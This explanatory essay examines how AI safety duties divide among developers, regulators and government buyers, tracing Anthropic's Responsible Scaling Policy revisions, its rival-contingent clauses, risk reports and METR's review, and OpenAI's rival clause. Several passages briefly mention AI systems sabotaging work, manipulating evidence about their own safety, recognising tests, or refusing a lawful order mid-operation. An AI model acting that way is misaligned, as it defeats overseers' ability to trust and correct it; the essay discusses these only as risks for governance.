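# Who is responsible for AI safety: developers, governments and procurement authorities

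## The three parties and the duties they divide

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI models from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. Three parties share that work: the companies that develop the models, states as regulators, and states as customers. No settled rule divides the work among them. It is unclear, for example, who is responsible for the consequences if the military asks for a model without the supplier's limits.

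The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made roughly that request in February 2026. He wanted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to stop prohibiting their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the dispute went to court.

### Three duties

"Responsible" covers three separate duties here. Setting the limit means deciding what a model may do, or how dangerous it may become before stronger safeguards apply. Checking means finding out whether people keep to the limit, by testing the model, auditing the developer or watching how customers use the model. Answering for harm means facing the consequences when something goes wrong, which may be damages, a fine, a lost contract or, at the mild end, an embarrassing public explanation.

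If the supplier gives way and delivers the unrestricted model, the military has set the limit and may be the only party able to check it, since a supplier can often see little of a classified network. That seems to be a reason for the military to answer for the harm as well. But the supplier trained the model and knows, or ought to know, where it fails. If people die because of a defect in the model, and the order itself was reasonable, the customer's request is a weak defence for the supplier.

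If the supplier keeps its limits on the model, the model might refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation, and soldiers would bear the consequences of a limit the company set. An official could reasonably object that nobody elected the company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and on the societies that govern it. Under his plan, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test it, and regulators could block its release. This would move much of the checking, and part of the limit-setting, out of the company. None of the five principles Mathur lists concerns compensation, so the plan would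 leave the duty to answer for harm largely unchanged.

### Developers, regulators and buyers

Developers see a model's abilities before anyone else, and they can decide not to release it. But they compete with each other and earn money by releasing models, which is the main reason not to leave all three duties with them.

A state regulates when its legislature passes a statute and its agencies and courts apply it. The statute covers every firm in scope, whether or not the firm agrees. Governments can also broker voluntary promises from firms, backed by the prospect of legislation.

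A state acts as a buyer through procurement authorities, which are public bodies that buy AI or set the terms on which other public bodies buy it. US examples include the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for civilian agencies. A procurement authority bargains like any other customer, though with a very large budget, and has no leverage over a firm that does not want its business.

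One government can be both regulator and buyer because the two roles rest on different powers and belong to different offices. A legislature can debate a law on model testing in the same week that a ministry signs a contract for a model. Their aims can differ, since the regulator's job is to get safeguards that hold for everybody, while the buyer wants a tool that follows its staff's instructions.

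The roles can also overlap. In March 2026, after a dispute over its terms as a customer, the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. The government could then forbid its contractors and subcontractors to use Anthropic's products, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

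### Four kinds of document

Most AI safety rules appear in one of four kinds of document, and the important difference is who can enforce each kind.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer's own board and officers, unless a statute gives a regulator that power |
| Usage policy | The developer | Its customers | The developer, by refusing requests or cutting off access |
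| Contract | Supplier and buyer | Those two parties | Either party, in court or by ending the deal |
| Statute | The legislature | Every firm in its scope | Regulators and courts |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that require the developer to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). Under version 3.4 (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Members of the public have no direct way to make Anthropic comply with the policy.

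A usage policy governs customers. Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest revision, in force from 12 November 2026, includes changes on weapons, surveillance, election interference and high-risk uses in health and finance. The company enforces the policy, partly through its models, some of which can close a conversation with a persistently abusive user. The limits the Pentagon wanted removed were usage terms. These terms are separate from a developer's safety framework, and a developer could in principle weaken either without changing the other.

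A contract can extend a supplier's limits to other firms or release a customer from them. In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) promised that its contracts with the firms that distribute its models would bind them to the same or similar safety measures. An "any lawful use" term in a government contract, by contrast, lets the government use a model for every legal purpose, even those the supplier's usage policy prohibits. The only written limits on the government's use are then those set by law.

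### Three meanings of "industry baseline"

Developers and governments often judge a company's conduct against an industry baseline, meaning a level of safeguards or of existing risk. The phrase has three different meanings, and which one is used can decide whether a company passes.

A safety baseline can be defined by what rivals do, as it is in part of Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic undertakes to match competitors' safeguards that are more effective than its own and that it could adopt at similar cost. Such a baseline rises when one company improves its safeguards, but stays the same if every company waits for the others.

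One way to judge a company's conduct is against a written standard. In 2023, the companies that made commitments at the White House agreed to join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A written standard stays the same when a rival releases something reckless, and an auditor can compare a company's conduct with it line by line. But it can become outdated, because AI models change every few months.

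The remaining meaning is the risk that already exists in the world. In its first RSP, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. A comparison like this gives the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools.

It is hard to decide whether "other available models" should count in the baseline. In an invented example, the yearly chance of some catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 without advanced AI. One capable model, from either of two developers, raises it to 5 in 1,000. Having both models on the market raises it only to 5.5 in 1,000, because the second gives an attacker little extra help. Each model therefore adds 4 in 1,000 when compared with textbooks, but only 0.5 when compared with a world that already has the other model. If both developers use the second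 comparison, they report a combined increase of 1 in 1,000, while the actual increase is 4.5, so 3.5 goes unreported.

Anthropic saw this problem in 2023, when a footnote to its first RSP excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". The footnote added that a catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's. There is also a serious argument that if the rival's model is out and will stay out, holding back a second one lowers the total risk only slightly and may leave the field to the least careful firm. Anthropic now accepts some of this reasoning. Version 3.4 allows the company to argue from "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but the board and the Trust must both approve when the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

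By the arithmetic, the 2023 rule is better for assigning blame, and the newer one is better for predicting what a single company's restraint would achieve. A developer that has predicted the effect of its own restraint has not thereby settled the question of blame.

### From promises to law

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies named in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the official fact sheet. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises. The companies would:

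- test models internally and with outsiders for dangerous uses, including weapons and cyberattacks
- share information on risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
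- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change

The government promised to take executive action and work towards bipartisan legislation. The companies intended their promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Read literally, they did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4. Some of the promises involved outside oversight, but the text did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as Fortune (2023) pointed out the day they were announced. The promises therefore set a loose limit but assigned the other two duties to no one.

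Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had suggested the idea, and Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. The policy adapted the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2 was at level 2, and a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at level 3, with stricter security and testing.

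Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger with a sixfold margin before the danger point, so that a model that passed the trigger point between two tests would still be below the danger point. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training.

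Anthropic's first RSP was much more exact than anything in the White House text, and it left nearly everything to the company. Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and reported the results to its own board. The policy gave governments almost no duties. Somebody else's conduct could still release Anthropic from its promise. In an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen the rules substantially, but only in consultation with governmental authorities.

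The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 extended the model to other firms. At a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea secured them from 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has no exception for what rivals do, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and change its approach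 later if it explains why in public.

Governments took on somewhat more at Seoul than they had in Washington. At the close of the summit, the UK government announced that twenty-seven nations had agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. Governments were already finding it harder to check developers' systems. Four developers had agreed in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the companies' Seoul commitments but said in the same government release that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

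In its announcement of RSP version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) observed that California, New York and the European Union had started to require safety frameworks from frontier developers, but it found little progress at the US federal level. Contract terms have also become a source of dispute. On 25 September 2026, a month after a California court struck down a parallel measure, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

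## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its dependence on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) rested on a promise about the company's own models. The last edition from that period, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". This test did not depend on how careful other developers were, although the first edition made an exception for extreme emergencies. An earlier edition allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was still well short of the danger thresholds, or if the company had put the stricter safeguards in place and tested again to confirm that it needed no more.

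Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this promise with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do. The second covers what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic no longer commits to following the second list unilaterally. Instead, it has adopted some competitor-contingent commitments, which bind a developer only if its rivals meet stated conditions.

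The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First edition |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; dropped the sixfold safety margin and the three-month testing interval |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for weapons help to moderately resourced states; dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
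| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the automated research threshold; made clear that Anthropic may pause even where no promise about rivals applies |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
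| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again; guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where all regular-clearance staff had been entitled to them |

Anthropic began loosening the policy's details well before version 3.0. It dropped the sixfold margin after thirteen months because it concluded that the science of testing could not support so precise a number. But until version 3.0, it kept the rule that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

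Version 3.4 of the policy seems to be the latest. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) was still working from it on 12 November and found no entry on Anthropic's policy page dated after August.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.4 of the policy has four capability thresholds. Two cover AI that can help make chemical and biological weapons, one for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds and the other for helping well-funded teams make new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems in positions where their sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic gives both its own plan and its recommendation for the industry. It expects to keep meeting both at the threshold for known weapons, but they are harder to meet at the higher thresholds.

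A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Such weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, to more kinds of use. It will also study the most worrying routes to such a weapon and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

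The industry recommendation is much harder to satisfy. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause this sort of harm, whether by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require safeguards that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably get around, and security at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic could therefore complete every task in its own plan and still be unable to make the argument it recommends to others, because the recommendation requires a result that those tasks may not achieve.

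The threshold for automated research and development (R&D) has a similar gap, and a more complicated definition. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also considers it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which three things must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress, compared both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
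- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9).

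In July, Anthropic clarified that, under this definition, AI tools could speed up research a great deal without crossing the threshold, if other sources of progress dried up and the overall pace stayed flat. Anthropic says it aims to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Critics could fairly reply that a company might come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without ever crossing the threshold.

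At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from human and AI insiders. It also wants its own staff to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

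Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to cover the chief executive. The policy also recommends that developers assume AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

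### The three clauses of Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains the promises that depend on competitors. The two that can force a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the automated R&D threshold. A model that crossed the novel weapons threshold but not the automated R&D threshold would trigger neither promise.

The opening clause applies when Anthropic leads. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so a company six months ahead would have to wait at most about six months. A firm promise seems sensible here, because no less careful developer can overtake Anthropic while it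 waits.

Another clause covers rivals with strong safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can. Because the condition applies to all such competitors, it fails if even one is careless.

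The remaining clause requires Anthropic only to make a significant effort to match competitors' better safeguards, without having to delay anything in the meantime.

No clause covers rivals that are close behind and have weak safeguards, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic keeps its company plans in that case, and it says in the introduction to the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no clause applies, but that leaves the decision open. A single careless competitor can remove the duty to delay, because Anthropic has no secure lead if that competitor is about to catch up, and the competitors are not all careful if it already has.

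Anthropic decides which condition holds. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, makes the judgement calls on what the text means. The officer and the chief executive then make the final decision on risk assessments and any deployment that follows. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, unless a marginal-risk argument requires their approval. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's stock market prospectus.

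The burden of proof also favours continuing development. Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, and those companies keep much of that evidence secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which condition holds. The rule could instead require Anthropic to wait unless it has strong evidence that a careless rival is about to overtake it. That would still address the worry about careless rivals, but Anthropic would have to wait when it lacked evidence.

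### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's policy depends on rivals because of a collective-action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues in version 3.4 that society cares about the total risk from AI, which no single company controls. If a careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace. The careful developer also loses some of its influence on policy and its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

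This example uses invented numbers to show what the argument assumes. A careful developer has 40% of all AI use, with a risk of 0.5 per unit of use. Its rivals have the other 60%, with a risk of 2.0 per unit.

| Invented case | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The careful developer stays | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 | 1.4 |
| It leaves and all its users switch to rivals | 1.0 × 2.0 | 2.0 |
| It leaves, all its users switch, and rivals slow down so that their risk falls to 1.2 | 1.0 × 1.2 | 1.2 |
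| It leaves and only a fifth of its users switch, while the rest stop using AI | 0.68 × 2.0 | 1.36 |

If every user switches and the rivals carry on as before, leaving raises the risk from 1.4 to 2.0, and Anthropic's argument holds. If its exit also slows the rivals, leaving is safer only if they become more than 30% less dangerous, which would bring their risk below 1.4. That is a lot to expect from one company's departure. Leaving would also be safer if fewer than a quarter of the users switched, but that seems implausible for a product with good substitutes.

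But the old RSP required a pause, which can be temporary. In the same invented world, the careful developer might withdraw for two months and return with better safeguards that cut its own risk from 0.5 to 0.2. If total risk is 2.0 during the pause and 1.28 for the other ten months, the average over the year is 1.4, the same as without a pause. Any further improvement, or any benefit after the first year, makes the pause safer overall. The collective-action argument is therefore much stronger against leaving for good than against a short pause that produces better safeguards.

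The example also assumes that risk comes from use. This fits weapons fairly well, since an attacker refused by one model can try another, but it fits automated research badly. If the danger is that a company loses control of a model during development, another careful developer is another place where this could happen. Without the developer's contribution of 0.2, the total would fall to 1.2, unless its absence led rivals to train more or take more risks. Anthropic would have to justify staying by its influence and safety research, which are hard to quantify. Awkwardly, the clauses requiring delay concern the automated research threshold, not the weapons ones.

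The evidence on how rivals and users would behave is only indirect, but some of it supports Anthropic's assumptions. Customers seem to compare suppliers. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi connects with a period of weaker practical quality in its models relative to competitors'. Rivals also do not appear to have waited when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei estimated in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. However, he has an interest in showing that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage, and the case concerned the release of one model, not a halt in training.

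There is some evidence, however, that rivals sometimes follow. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of the first RSP, though publishing a framework demands much less of a company than pausing. Anthropic has also withheld details of how AI speeds up its research, partly because it fears that they would help competitors go faster. If a leading company's methods do speed up rivals when they leak, the company might slow those rivals somewhat by doing less frontier research. None of this is strong evidence about the effects of a long pause in training. In the July policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones press ahead, "has not yet arisen".

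### The dropped pledge to pause

Many readers took version 3.0 as a broken promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company could not be sure it was safe. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. GovAI's analysis supports the critics' basic point that Anthropic had committed to pausing.

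In the harshest version of the complaint, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets the history of the pledge beside the company's valuation, which was around $4 billion when Anthropic made the pledge, $183 billion in September 2025, and $380 billion when it dropped the pledge. The article does not claim that one caused the other, and it finds the company's reasoning sound. The article's concern is that sound reasoning was enough to remove the industry's firmest safety commitment as soon as it became a competitive disadvantage.

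Defenders first reply that the pledge was never absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier editions, Anthropic also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company had committed itself irrevocably.

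This is a good answer to the charge of deception but a weaker one to the charge that the protection has gone. People wanted the pledge mainly for times when competition made it hard to keep. If the company can withdraw it at those times, they have less protection than they thought, even if the company disclosed this condition honestly.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety. In its official explanation, the company said it had expected that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade governments and rivals to act. But the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not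 show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials did not help much, because more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

One company may also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. The highest security level on RAND's scale, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to RAND, and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have nominally kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach. It decided that this would defeat the purpose and rewrote the policy before reaching those levels. That seems to me the more honest of those two options, but Anthropic could also have kept the duty to pause and accepted that the pause might be long.

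The critics' best evidence comes from the same explanation. Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build better classifiers against biological and chemical misuse, and it activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. The hard commitment therefore worked at the one level where the company had to meet it, though nobody can now find out whether it would have worked at the next level.

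### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic now relies on publicity, rather than the threat of a pause, to hold itself to its safety goals. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, including a "regulatory ladder" of proposed rules that become stricter as risks grow. The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it, but the penalty for doing so is embarrassment.

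Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that assesses how dangerous its models are and explains what it has done about the danger and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose it too. If Anthropic defends a decision by pointing to rivals, it must also compare their abilities and safeguards with its own and list what it has done to get better regulation. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

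In August 2026 Anthropic published a new *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It was less confident about faults it had not found. It considered severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment very unlikely, but thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model had such misalignment. The report listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

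METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, checked the part on automated R&D after reading the private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although, as Zinner notes, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

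Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, although it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. On the policy's illustrative numbers, that would turn a yearly gain of 9 into about 76, compared with 81 at the threshold. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to two.

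METR's broader study, published on the same day in November, suggests that such precision is not possible anyway. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. The gap between that estimate and the 1.9-fold acceleration illustrates the policy's warning that doubling researchers' productivity does not double the rate of progress, though self-reported productivity is also unreliable.

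The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

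I find the second reason more persuasive than the first, but both have the same effect. An outsider saw the evidence and could disagree publicly, which is a real improvement on self-grading. But it could not show readers why it disagreed, and it had no power to stop anything.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. In August Anthropic had not placed any model above the automated R&D threshold, so METR's review went beyond what the rule on redacted reports required.

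### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its RSP. A Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), does not specify which part. Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator strongly suggest it was the automated R&D threshold.

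Zinner traced the relevant paragraph through three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it expected it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

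In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a technical report dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This statement and the one in the prospectus can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because the card assesses one model and the prospectus concerns the company's trend. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects. This is reasonable, because a company that waits for benchmarks of finished models will notice an acceleration late.

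Outsiders cannot check an expectation very well, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's evidence at least makes the determination believable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had already concluded from her colleagues' study that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line.

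The filing does not show that new safeguards came into force that day, as they had with level 3 in 2025, although the word "activated" may suggest it. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further, and on 12 November Zinner could find no separate announcement. Under the policy, meeting the threshold brings in the company's own plans for logging, security research and alignment tests, many of which were already goals in the roadmap, while the measures for the whole industry remain recommendations.

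It is less clear whether the other duties apply. Anthropic could argue that the rule on outside review and the clauses requiring delay do not apply yet, because they depend on a highly capable model and it has not identified one. The clause for when Anthropic leads is harder to avoid, because it also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop", which is at least close to what the filing describes.

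Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. METR's study cannot provide it because it examined only Anthropic, and OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher of its own by March 2028. Strong evidence that every competitor is careful would be just as hard to find. Anthropic has therefore probably met its most serious threshold in the one situation that no promise in Appendix A covers.

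Anthropic's other statements are mixed. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down further only if the industry does. He says Anthropic also claims there that it will lose to its rivals unless AI does more of its AI development. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, accuses the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while selling the same technology to investors as a competitive advantage.

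On the first day of trading, however, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the promise, which has no condition about rivals. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it was delaying the start of its next big training run. On 30 November, the company put the delay at six weeks or more. Taken at face value, Amodei's promise restores much of what the company gave up in February, but it is not in version 3.4, and he can withdraw it without asking the board.

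## How other developers' frameworks refer to rivals

Anthropic has made no promise about what it would do if a careless rival were close behind. OpenAI has had a clause since April 2025 that allows it to loosen its safeguards in much the same case. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has no separate clause of this kind, but its staff may consider rivals' models at several points when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

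### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability, with two capability thresholds for each: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold opens up a new kind of route, and OpenAI must have the safeguards while it is still developing the model. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

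The rival clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, provided that:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
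- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

Critics objected almost at once. Fortune (2025) reported that one complaint centred on the line "we may adjust our requirements". That line sounds looser than the full clause, which sets strict conditions for any adjustment and requires a minimum level of safeguards. But OpenAI itself judges whether those conditions are met, and it would save time and money if it found that a rival was careless. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

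OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. When the advisory group judges whether a release's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. None of the three conditions applies to this step. The group could find modest safeguards sufficient because a rival's model already poses the danger, and OpenAI could still say that it had not lowered its requirements.

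OpenAI's promise to publish its reasons for major releases is a partial remedy, though the company may redact or summarise them. A more basic problem is that the requirements are vague, and a company with loose requirements has less need of a formal exception to them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when the 2025 edition came out, found the new structure more sensible but complained that OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

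### What happened to the clause in 2026

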